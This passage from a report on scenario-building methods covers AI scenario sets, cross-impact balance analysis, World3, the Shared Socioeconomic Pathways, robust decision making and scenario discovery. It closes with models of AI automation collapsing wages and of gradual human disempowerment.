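Experts who vote for interesting scenarios may well pass over the most likely ones. The Office also wanted scenarios that would test policies, so it left out any that were largely benign. None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, on a scale of 1 to 5. The scores partly reflect the Office's aims for the set, but a reader could easily take them to mean that experts expected countries to cooperate badly.

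For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science made job losses and AI use separate factors, because AI could be widely used without replacing many workers. It now had six factors and scored each from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems much better than those of 2026. The Office kept many of the earlier themes, rewrote all the narratives and added a more hopeful scenario called "Augmented Growth".

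The extra factors show differences that a two-axis grid might miss. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 3 for access and 4 for security. "Open Frontier" scores 5 for access and 2 for security, because many more people can use and misuse the technology. The Office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, cost or distrust could keep very capable systems out of most workplaces.

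The Centre for Future Generations started with a larger grid before arranging its scenarios on two axes. Its team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The team treated each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

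The Centre then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to discard. Some were nearly contradictory. For example, if one American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead over China can't be less than a year. The Centre discarded others for reasons unrelated to consistency. It left out worlds where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it did not consider these worlds unlikely.

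Any combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions covers a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations, so a few deletions can skew the whole set. Two of the Centre's deletions apply only to slow-progress worlds, where AI has not sped up its own research. The first removes worlds with an escalating race between the United States and China. The second removes worlds where researchers have not found a reliable way to give very advanced AI its developers' goals, on the grounds that this problem is less pressing when AI is less capable. Together they remove 192 of the 256 slow-progress worlds and none of the 256 fast ones. Taken literally, the second deletion also seems backwards, because it leaves only slow-progress worlds where researchers have already solved the problem.

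Two of the published rules also contradict their explanations. As printed, the rule on downloadable models deletes the worlds in which safeguards fail, but the Centre writes that it kept those worlds and dropped the ones without misuse. The rule about the American lead has a similar error. These are probably editing mistakes, but anyone who followed the printed rules would get a different set of scenarios from the Centre's. Readers can find such errors only because the Centre published its rules.

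The team grouped what was left into about ten storylines, using its own judgement of which futures policymakers most needed to see. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The draft of "Arms Race" assumed that competition between states would lead to acute conflict. After some experts argued that rivals might hold back for years, the Centre wrote one ending for each possibility. It decided against adding likelihoods so that readers would take every scenario seriously.

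### Cross-impact balances

A cross-consistency assessment shows only whether two values can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, is designed to show whether one value makes the other more likely and whether a world with both would last. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the method's mathematics.

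Experts score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from +3 to −3. To test a combination, an analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the rest of the combination. The combination is consistent if every value in it scores at least as high as the other values of the same factor.

An invented example has three factors: world politics (cooperation or rivalry), energy (clean or fossil) and the economy (growth or stagnation). The table shows how strongly each value on the left promotes each value at the top. The opposite value gets the same score with the sign reversed, so −3 for growth means +3 for stagnation.

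| Influence of | on cooperation | on clean energy | on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | | +2 | +1 |
| Rivalry | | −1 | −3 |
| Clean energy | +1 | | +1 |
| Fossil energy | −1 | | +1 |
| Growth | +2 | −1 | |
| Stagnation | −2 | 0 | |

One possible combination is rivalry, fossil energy and growth. Cooperation gets −1 from fossil energy and +2 from growth, a total of +1, so those two conditions favour cooperation over rivalry. Growth gets −3 from rivalry and +1 from fossil energy, a total of −2, so those two favour stagnation over growth. The combination is therefore inconsistent, even though all three conditions can coexist for a while.

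Only two of the eight combinations are consistent. For cooperation, clean energy and growth, the column totals are +3, +1 and +2, so these values support one another. Rivalry, fossil energy and stagnation also support one another, with totals of −3, −1 and −2.

Analysts can also trace how an inconsistent world would change. Under one rule, they change only the factor with the largest imbalance, then recalculate. In the world of rivalry, fossil energy and growth, that factor is the economy. Changing growth to stagnation produces the bad stable world, and the process stops. Under this rule, each of the two stable worlds attracts four of the eight combinations, counting itself. If all the inconsistent factors change at once, each stable world attracts only two, and the other four combinations end up in a loop. Weimer-Jehle shows that the choice of rule never affects which worlds are consistent,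 but it can affect how many others lead to them.

The method also picks up indirect effects. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Two of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same view because they both listen to Helen, although neither influences the other.

The most ambitious recent use is a model of the whole world in 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) divides civilization into eleven factors, such as energy, health and type of government, each with three to five possible values, which gives 4.05 million combinations. The team, at the Cascade Institute in Canada, made more than 1,800 judgements about how the factors influence one another and found eleven consistent combinations. Nine are similar futures of authoritarianism, inequality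 and conflict, one is a general collapse, and one, the "Hope attractor", has strong democracies, little violence and rapid technological progress. Even this future has 2.5 to 4°C of warming, according to *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026).

Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent futures the world's "most probable" ones because they reinforce themselves and can therefore last. The method does not establish that these futures are the most probable, because a stable state is likely only if the world can reach it. Inconsistent worlds also occur, since the present world is inconsistent in the model.

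The team also counts how many of the other combinations lead to each stable future, but this count isn't a probability either. It treats all four million combinations as equally likely starting points, much as Wigley and Raper did with the SRES scenarios. It also depends on how finely the team divides each factor, since splitting one value into two doubles the number of combinations that contain it. The count for the hopeful future rose from about 10,000 in 2025, when the model changed all inconsistent factors at once, to roughly 67,000 in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), after the team had revised the model and switched to changing one factor at a time. That is still less than 2 per cent of the total, compared with about 1.8 million combinations that lead to a future of general deterioration.

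The results also depend on the scores. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that influences cancel out, or that the experts don't know, and the model treats all three alike. As a check, the team taught Claude how the model works and asked it to produce its own scores. Forty per cent were identical to the team's, and 86 per cent were within one point. Claude's scores led to six stable futures instead of ten. Five were bad, and one was almost the same as the team's hopeful one.

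This is some evidence that the hopeful future does not depend on a few unusual judgements. But it is not an independent test, because Claude learned the model from the team and had presumably trained on much of the same research. The rest of the set is sensitive to the scores, since mostly small differences in them removed several stable futures.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash play all five members of an expert panel on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three values each and agreed on a score for every influence between them, 1,890 scores in all. Few human panels would have the patience to score that many. Readers can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

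Ross and Ross also partly address the problem of zeros. Their panel rates its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and the computer varies the scores at random over many runs, varying low-confidence scores more. A zero given with high confidence therefore stays close to zero, while a zero that reflects ignorance may become +1 in one run and −2 in the next. The runs show which futures remain despite uncertainty about the scores.

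The simulated experts had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. But one model played all five, so any error it makes about German electricity grids could appear in every expert's reasoning. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for different experts. However, models trained on similar text may share many errors.

They also caution that a combination can pass the mathematical test and still not make a coherent story. In the invented example, cooperation, clean energy and growth support one another once all three are in place. But a writer whose story starts in a world of rivalry and fossil fuels still has to explain which country gave up coal first and why it trusted the others to follow.

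## Building a set from simulation models

A grid shows which conditions can exist together, but not how they would change from one year to the next. A simulation model calculates these changes using equations that link quantities such as population, output and pollution. A computer uses one year's values to work out the next year's and repeats the calculation until it reaches the horizon. Some scenario builders choose a few sets of assumptions and run the model once for each. Others write stories first and then calculate figures to match. Still others run the model thousands of times and look for scenarios in the results.

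### A few chosen runs: World3

The best-known long-range model is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy businesspeople, officials and academics. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used it to examine what happens when a growing population and economy approach the limits of a finite planet. The simulations run from 1900 to 2100.

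World3 tracks five main quantities for the world as a whole: population, capital (such as factories and machinery), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that return to where they started, connect these quantities. Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more of the equipment needed to build factories. Other loops restrain growth. For example, more people means less food per person, which raises the death rate.

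In the "standard run", people go on behaving much as they did between 1900 and 1970. Industry grows until resources become scarce. Mining then takes more and more capital, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. As industry shrinks, farms lose their supply of fertilizer and machinery, food runs short and population falls.

Meadows and colleagues then added new technologies, most of them starting in 1975. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

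| Change | What ends growth before 2100 |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Scarce resources |
| Twice as many resources | Pollution |
| Resource use per unit of output falls to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Farmland yields twice as much | Pollution |
| Couples have only the children they want | Food, resources and pollution together |

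Doubling the resources makes little difference because consumption grows exponentially. The standard run starts from a supply that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a rate *r*, a supply that would last *s* years if use stayed constant runs out after ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. With growth of 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76.

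The technologies fail for a similar reason. Each is a single improvement, while industry keeps growing. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, it quadruples in 35 years, which cancels a one-off cut of three-quarters in pollution per unit of output. If pollution per unit fell by 4 per cent every year instead, total pollution would stay roughly constant for as long as the improvement continued. The dispute over World3 therefore depends heavily on whether technology improves in occasional steps or steadily enough to keep up with growth.

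To avoid collapse, Meadows and colleagues had to stop both growth loops, so they set births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to the wear on existing capital from 1990. They also cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, protected the soil, made equipment last longer, and moved spending towards food and services. Population and capital then stay steady until 2100, with an average income about three times the world average at the time of the study. In a less abrupt version, couples want two children on average and have perfect birth control. The world still stabilizes, but with more people and less for each person. If the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, the world uses about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it would in 125 years with the earlier start.

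Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, write that World3 tends to collapse because of four assumptions: growth is exponential, the planet has fixed limits, people notice and respond to scarcity late, and the limits shrink when people exceed them. Delays let growth overshoot the limits. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having too few children to replace themselves, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

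Economists objected that World3 has no prices. In a real market, a scarce metal becomes more expensive, so people use less of it, find substitutes and invest in new mines. Other critics thought people in the model had too little foresight. They also pointed out that someone using it in 1900 would have predicted disaster in the twentieth century, since nobody could have foreseen the high-yield crops of the 1960s.

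The team had a reasonable defence of its numbers. Hardly any data existed on how global pollution affects life expectancy, for instance, so the researchers tried several curves, and the general pattern of growth and collapse stayed the same. They concluded that the structure of the loops mattered much more than the exact figures. But that conclusion makes the economists' objection more serious, because a missing price mechanism is a fault in the structure.

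Meadows and colleagues insisted that their runs were not predictions. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, but not where. By strict definitions, the runs are projections. Yet they also called a sudden decline the "most probable result" of continued growth, and said that growth would "certainly" stop within a century if the system did not change. A handful of runs from one model can support these claims only if the model's assumptions are themselves probable or certain. Researchers have since compared the runs with what happened. According to Herrington (2022), one of World3's creators has used the same modelling technique in a newer world model, Earth4All.

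World3 still lets anyone change one assumption, leave the rest alone and see what follows, which hand-built sets rarely allow. The finding that removing one limit exposes the next came from doing this repeatedly. Few people could have reached it by tracing a hundred or so interacting causes in their heads.

### Stories first, figures afterwards: the SSPs

Climate researchers built the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways by starting with the end result and working backward. They set up two axes, one for how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and the other for how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. They then worked out what kind of society would belong in each corner and added a fifth pathway in the middle.

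| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Population in 2100 | Average income in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easy | Easy | 7 billion | $82,000 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate | 9 billion | $60,000 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | 13 billion | $22,000 |
| SSP4, inequality | Easy | Hard | 9 billion | $38,000 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easy | 7 billion | $138,000 |

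The figures are rounded from the first published versions, with incomes in 2005 dollars. SSP4 shows why the set has two axes. In that scenario, a small, well-connected elite controls advanced energy technology and can cut emissions fairly easily, while most people are too poor to protect themselves from floods or failed harvests. In SSP5, people are rich enough to build sea walls but depend on coal, oil and gas.

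To turn the stories into figures, experts first translated each one into trends, such as high or low fertility, slow or fast growth in schooling, and open or restricted trade, with separate trends for different groups of countries. Demographers used these trends to calculate population by age, sex and education. Economists then projected each country's output, based partly on the size and education of its workforce.

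Six teams fed the results into integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and climate. Each model estimates how much energy people will want, then calculates which fuels and power stations will supply it, usually by finding the cheapest mix. The story determines many of the costs. Renewable energy gets cheaper quickly in SSP1, for example, while SSP5 has plenty of cheap fossil fuel. The model adds up the emissions, and a simple climate model estimates the warming they would cause.

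Finally, the teams added climate policies of different strengths. A label such as SSP5-8.5 combines a story with a heating level like those of the RCPs. The teams could not model some combinations. For example, none found a way to hold SSP3 to 2.6 watts per square metre, roughly the level needed to keep warming below 2°C, because its rival blocs cooperate too little and too late. This is similar to a cross-consistency assessment, but the conflict is identified by calculation instead of a panel's judgement. The result shows only that the teams found no solution with the costs and technologies in their models.

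Simulation models also expose contradictions that a writer might miss. A story with 13 billion people, poor harvests and expanding forests would fail because there would not be enough land. Haqq-Misra and colleagues had no such check on their thousand-year scenarios, which included the mismatched Dyson sphere.

The figures look more precise than the stories justify, because a phrase like "medium fertility" could mean many different numbers. The story for SSP2 has not changed, but its first version had about 9 billion people in 2100, and KC's newer projections imply about 10 billion. The pathways also differ partly because a different team, using a different model, produced the main version of each one.

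The SSPs leave out some outcomes because of how the researchers set up the calculation. Average income rises in all five pathways, even SSP3. In World3, a resource shortage can shrink the economy, but in the SSPs economic growth is an input to the energy models, so neither shortages nor climate damage can reduce it. Without climate policy, SSP5 therefore has the richest population and also the most warming, close to 5°C. The researchers left out climate damage so that others could study it separately, but a reader who takes SSP5 for a complete picture of the future will be badly misled. The SSPs have no probabilities attached, and neither did the earlier SRES scenarios, which started the dispute over probabilities.

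### Many runs, sorted afterwards

World3's builders and the SSP teams decided in advance which futures to examine. RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes instead generated a large number of futures and identified the important ones by finding where a policy failed. They call this robust decision making. A robust policy does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

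As a demonstration, they looked for a policy that would keep both the economy and the environment healthy throughout the twenty-first century. They adapted a small model called Wonderland, which divides the world into rich countries (the North) and all others (the South). It has 43 inputs, including economic growth, the cost of cutting pollution and how well future governments notice damage. They chose it over more detailed models because those could not produce a wide enough range of futures.

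To judge a policy, they calculated its regret in each future:

regret = result of the best available policy − result of this policy

Each policy's score is the average yearly improvement in an index of income, life expectancy and, in some versions, the state of the environment. A policy's regret is the gap between its score and that of the best policy in the same future. In one future, the best policy scores 6 per cent a year and a strict pollution target scores −7, so the target's regret is 13 percentage points. A policy can have low regret even in a terrible future, as long as no other policy would do much better.

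Lempert and colleagues first tried policies that speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount. One of these, "Slight Speed-Up", adds a percentage point a year. They tested it on Wonderland's versions of three Global Scenario Group futures, one each from Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions. The policy had little or no regret in any of them, and it turned the Barbarization future into one close to Conventional Worlds.

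The policy did much worse across a wider range of rates for economic growth and the underlying fall in pollution. When the index included the environment and poor countries, the policy had very high regret in many futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. The Global Scenario Group's three futures sounded very different but lay close together in the model. A planner who relied on them would have approved a policy that could fail in a slightly worse version of the Barbarization scenario.

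Each of the 16 fixed policies failed in at least one future, because mild policies did too little when the danger was high and drastic ones wasted money when it was low. The researchers therefore designed policies that adjust to events. The best, "Safety Valve", sets a pollution target for 2010 but relaxes it if meeting it would cost more than 1 per cent of GDP.

They then looked for futures that would defeat Safety Valve. They drew 5,000 combinations of inputs, spread evenly over the plausible ranges, and kept the 2,278 that gave believable populations. Safety Valve's regret exceeded 2 percentage points in 51 of these, or about 2 per cent. That is a share of runs and not a probability, so the researchers calculated a threshold, as in the sea-wall example, above which another policy would be the better choice. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others.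 At exactly ten times, their combined probability would be:

(10 × 51) / (10 × 51 + 2,227) ≈ 19 per cent

Safety Valve is the better choice if the true figure is well below this. However, the calculation treats the futures within each group as equally likely, and Wonderland is too simple to guide real policy. For example, it cannot represent spending on schools or research. Lempert and colleagues offer the study only as a demonstration of the method.

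### Scenario discovery

A list of 51 failures, each described by 43 numbers, is too detailed to plan around, so it can't yet serve as a scenario set. Scenario discovery finds what the failures have in common. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as using algorithms to identify the future conditions in which a policy may produce unacceptable results. Those conditions become the scenario.

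Suppose a city tests a flood defence in 1,000 runs and it fails in 200. An algorithm finds that most failures occur when the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres and the population grows by more than a third. There are 180 runs in this region, and the defence fails in 150 of them. Two measures show how well the region describes the failures:

coverage = failures in the region / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75 per cent

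density = failures in the region / all runs in the region = 150 / 180 ≈ 83 per cent

The scenario "high seas, crowded city" therefore covers three-quarters of the failures and leaves out 50. About five in six of its runs are failures, and the defence works in the other 30.

Raising coverage usually lowers density, and vice versa. A region containing all 1,000 runs would have 100 per cent coverage but only 20 per cent density, while a tiny region around a few failures could have 100 per cent density but hardly any coverage. A scenario also has to be simple enough to explain, and *Scenario discovery* notes that these three aims often conflict.

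The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners, PRIM starts with a box around all the runs. It tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures among the runs left in the box, and repeats. Analysts who care more about coverage can choose one of the larger, earlier boxes. To find a second scenario, they can set aside the runs in the first box and start again with the rest.

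EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats an analysis by Bryant and Lempert with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. Each cut removes about a tenth of the remaining runs. The final box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage is 51 per cent (45 of 89). But the box restricts six inputs, and a scenario with six conditions is hard to remember or turn into a story.

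Some of the conditions may also be accidental, because when only a few dozen runs remain, PRIM can find a pattern in an input that has no real effect. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this overfitting among the method's drawbacks and recommends using a statistical test to discard any box with a condition that could easily have arisen by chance.

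The results depend heavily on what the analyst counts as a failure. *PRIM Analysis*, documentation for the energy-planning software OSeMOSYS-RDM, describes an option that selects the runs above the 75th percentile, such as the most expensive quarter. A quarter of the runs will then count as high-cost even if all of them are affordable. A fixed limit, such as the amount a government can spend, avoids this problem.

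Readers can also easily mistake density for a conditional forecast. In the flood example, the 83 per cent figure depends on how the analyst sampled the inputs other than sea level and crowding, so it is not the chance that the defence will fail if the seas are high and the city is crowded.

Steinmann (2024) writes that a good set should cover the developments that matter to the decision, with scenarios that are each plausible and distinct from one another. People who build sets by hand can make the scenarios distinct by choosing contrasting stories, but they usually have no way to check whether the set covers the developments that matter. Coverage measures this for the futures in the model, and it can reveal a dangerous combination of developments that no panel thought to discuss.

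### When the equations stop holding

Modellers fit equations to past data, and small errors in those equations grow with the length of the projection. If a model has the economy growing by 2 per cent a year and the true rate is 1.5 per cent, its estimate of the economy's size will be about 1.5 times the true figure after 80 years and 136 times the true figure after a thousand.

A model can fit the past well and still have the wrong equations. World3 roughly reproduced the years from 1900 to 1970, but a model with prices and faster innovation could have done so as well and then shown no collapse. Weather forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but Lempert and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a model of the next century. They also point out that a model's structure determines which futures it can show. World3 has no prices, so even a million runs would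 contain no future in which prices prevent a shortage.

Meadows and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They based their equations for family size and spending on an era of growth, and expected people to behave very differently in a collapse. They therefore considered each run valid only until its collapse began, which makes the collapse itself the least reliable part of each graph.

A change in who or what runs the economy would be harder still to model, because many equations describe human bodies and habits. In World3, resource use rises steeply with income and then levels off, following the pattern in the United States, where people with enough possessions spend more of their money on services. If machines ran factories for their own purposes, their resource use might never level off. The model also assumes that children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, whereas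 a factory could copy a machine in days. Hunger also slows growth in World3 by killing people, a limit that would not apply to machines.

The SSPs have a similar weakness. Their economists calculated output partly from the number of workers and their schooling, and that relationship would no longer hold if machines did nearly all the work. Economists who model full automation have to use a different equation.

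Lempert and colleagues tried to allow for such changes by asking experts at RAND to invent surprises that would defeat Safety Valve. The experts suggested a leap in technology, a global epidemic and a future generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing people today would recognize. The researchers rewrote parts of Wonderland to include each surprise, and Safety Valve still did fairly well. They admitted that the experts could probably have defeated it with more time or a more flexible model. Even in the virtual world, the strangest of the three surprises, people still make the decisions and only their preferences change.

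One remedy is to treat the equations themselves as a critical uncertainty. Builders could use a grid to choose a few different structures, such as an economy that needs workers and one that doesn't, then write a separate model for each and run it thousands of times. The model of an economy that doesn't need workers would be based on almost no past data, so its runs could show what follows from its assumptions but not whether such an economy would behave that way.

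## Scenarios in which automation makes people unnecessary

Some scenarios end in human obsolescence, in which machines do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, so the economy and institutions no longer need people. Writers usually describe four steps toward this outcome. First, machines become able to do more tasks. Wages then fall because employers have a cheaper alternative. Next, workers lose bargaining power, since a strike hardly hurts a firm that can run without them. Finally, people lose political influence because the state no longer needs them as taxpayers, officials or soldiers.

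A scenario can stop at any of these steps. Machines might do most tasks while wages keep rising, or wages might collapse while voters stay in charge and share out the profits.

The first step is well under way. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that leading models can complete in about half of attempts. According to its measurements, cited by the Government Office for Science, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks. Software is unusually easy to check, so progress may be slower in work that is harder to check.

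### When wages rise and when they collapse

For two centuries, wages have generally risen with automation, because machines made workers more productive at the tasks machines could not do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask when this pattern would end. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task a person can.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" divides work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by complexity. Its preferred measure of complexity is the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. At any moment, machines and people can both do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier, but only people can do those above it. The frontier rises exponentially as computing improves.

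Korinek and Suh also use the small tasks to answer the common objection that technology always creates new jobs. They agree that it does, but argue that new jobs recombine old tasks. For instance, writing instructions for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A new job therefore protects workers only if it includes tasks that machines can't yet do.

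The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. As long as people are scarce compared with machines, the tasks that only people can do hold up everything else, and wages stay high. Suppose an economy has *K* units of capital (such as machines, buildings and computers) and *L* units of labour, and one unit of either does the same amount of work. People lose their scarcity when machines can do this share of all tasks:

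share = *K* / (*K* + *L*)

With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, the threshold is reached when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 per cent. Spreading capital over those tasks and labour over the rest then gives every task the same amount of work, so a shortage of labour no longer limits production. Beyond that threshold, some people have to take tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

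Wages start to fall before automation makes people unnecessary. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which has ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Steadily rising wages are therefore weak evidence that automation will keep raising them.

Saving counteracts automation's effect on wages, because more capital makes labour scarcer again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, which seems plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite, automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation and wages collapse however much people save.

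If there is no maximum, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With the values Korinek and Suh choose for saving and productivity, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until that share is shrinking by 9 per cent a year. Beyond that point, faster automation lowers wage growth, and wages eventually collapse if the share shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year. Their formulas give long-run wage growth of 2 per cent a year if the share shrinks by 1 per cent a year, 18 per cent if it shrinks by 9 per cent, and 6 per cent if it shrinks by 15 per cent.

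All four simulated cases start with machines able to do about 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people falls by 1 per cent a year but never reaches zero | They rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
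| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The figures of 5 and 20 years come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI. All four cases are projections without probabilities.

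"Collapse" does not mean that wages fall to zero. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that the wage falls to about 36 per cent of its initial level and stays there. Meanwhile, in the two AGI scenarios, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year and doubles in size about every four years. That growth rate follows directly from their assumptions. A unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, a tenth of it wears out, and people discount the future by 4 per cent a year. The final 2 reflects how much people prefer steady spending:

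growth = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18 per cent

Changing the assumptions can reverse the results. If land or minerals in fixed supply account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. But if machines also automate research, productivity can rise fast enough to lift wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model, so the direction of wages in the very long run remains open.

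A society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If a government in the baseline AGI scenario held automation back starting in about year 14, wages would keep growing. But the country would give up a growing share of its potential output, eventually nearly all of it.

### A machine's running cost and the wage

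After wages collapse in this model, they have a floor because a unit of capital always does as much work as one worker and never gets cheaper to make, whereas actual computing does get cheaper. Suppose a translator needs an hour for a contract that a machine can translate equally well for £16. A client who cares only about price and quality won't pay the translator more than £16 an hour.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. If prices fell fourfold each year too, the most the translator could charge would drop to £4 after one year, £1 after two and 25p after three. The estimate extrapolates recent trends, and more advanced systems may need much more computing. But the contract is a fixed task, so a client would have no reason to buy a more advanced system.

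Many economists would object that people can always find work through comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can translate 100 contracts or write 20 lesson plans in an hour, while a person can do only one of either. The machine is faster at both, but each lesson plan it writes takes time in which it could have translated five contracts, while a person who writes one gives up only one contract. The machine's owner therefore gains by using it to translate and paying people to write lesson plans.

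This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. The machine can write a lesson plan for £1.25, so a person can earn at most £1.25 an hour writing them, which is five times what translation pays. For the person to earn £20 an hour, machine time would have to cost £400. It might cost that much if computing were so scarce that other buyers were willing to pay it, but not if firms can keep building more computers cheaply.

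The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long computing stays scarce. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects comparative advantage to keep people relevant in the short term but thinks AI will eventually become so effective and cheap that the argument no longer applies. Comparative advantage would still exist then, but people's wages would be too low to matter.

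Low wages make people poor only if they have no other income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which people lose their jobs because of widespread AI use and can't afford basic necessities. But in Korinek and Suh's model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wage collapses. Real countries lie between these extremes, and how their people fare depends on who owns the machines and whether governments tax the owners to support everyone else.

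### From wages to political weight

The institutional version of the argument concerns whether governments would keep supporting people who no longer work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever plotted against them.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another, which the researchers consider easier to overlook, is that none of these systems can run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People have money to spend mainly because firms need their work, and firms have to make what people want in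 order to sell to them.

States depend on people too. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police to follow orders, and human police can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens. If machines also did the policing, protest would be much less effective.

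The argument about culture is evolutionary. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create beliefs and pass them on to one another.

People might see all this coming and still fail to stop it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to faster rivals, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear defeat by one that automates its army. Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still afford to live, but they then rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

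Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar account, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. But the two processes could interfere with each other. Mass unemployment might reduce consumer spending or bring down governments, and investment in AI might stall before people had permanently lost their influence.

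The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Many countries that will adopt AI early have such institutions too. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

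Retired people are also difficult to explain with the theory. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have the support of workers who expect to retire one day, and they would lose that support if nobody worked.

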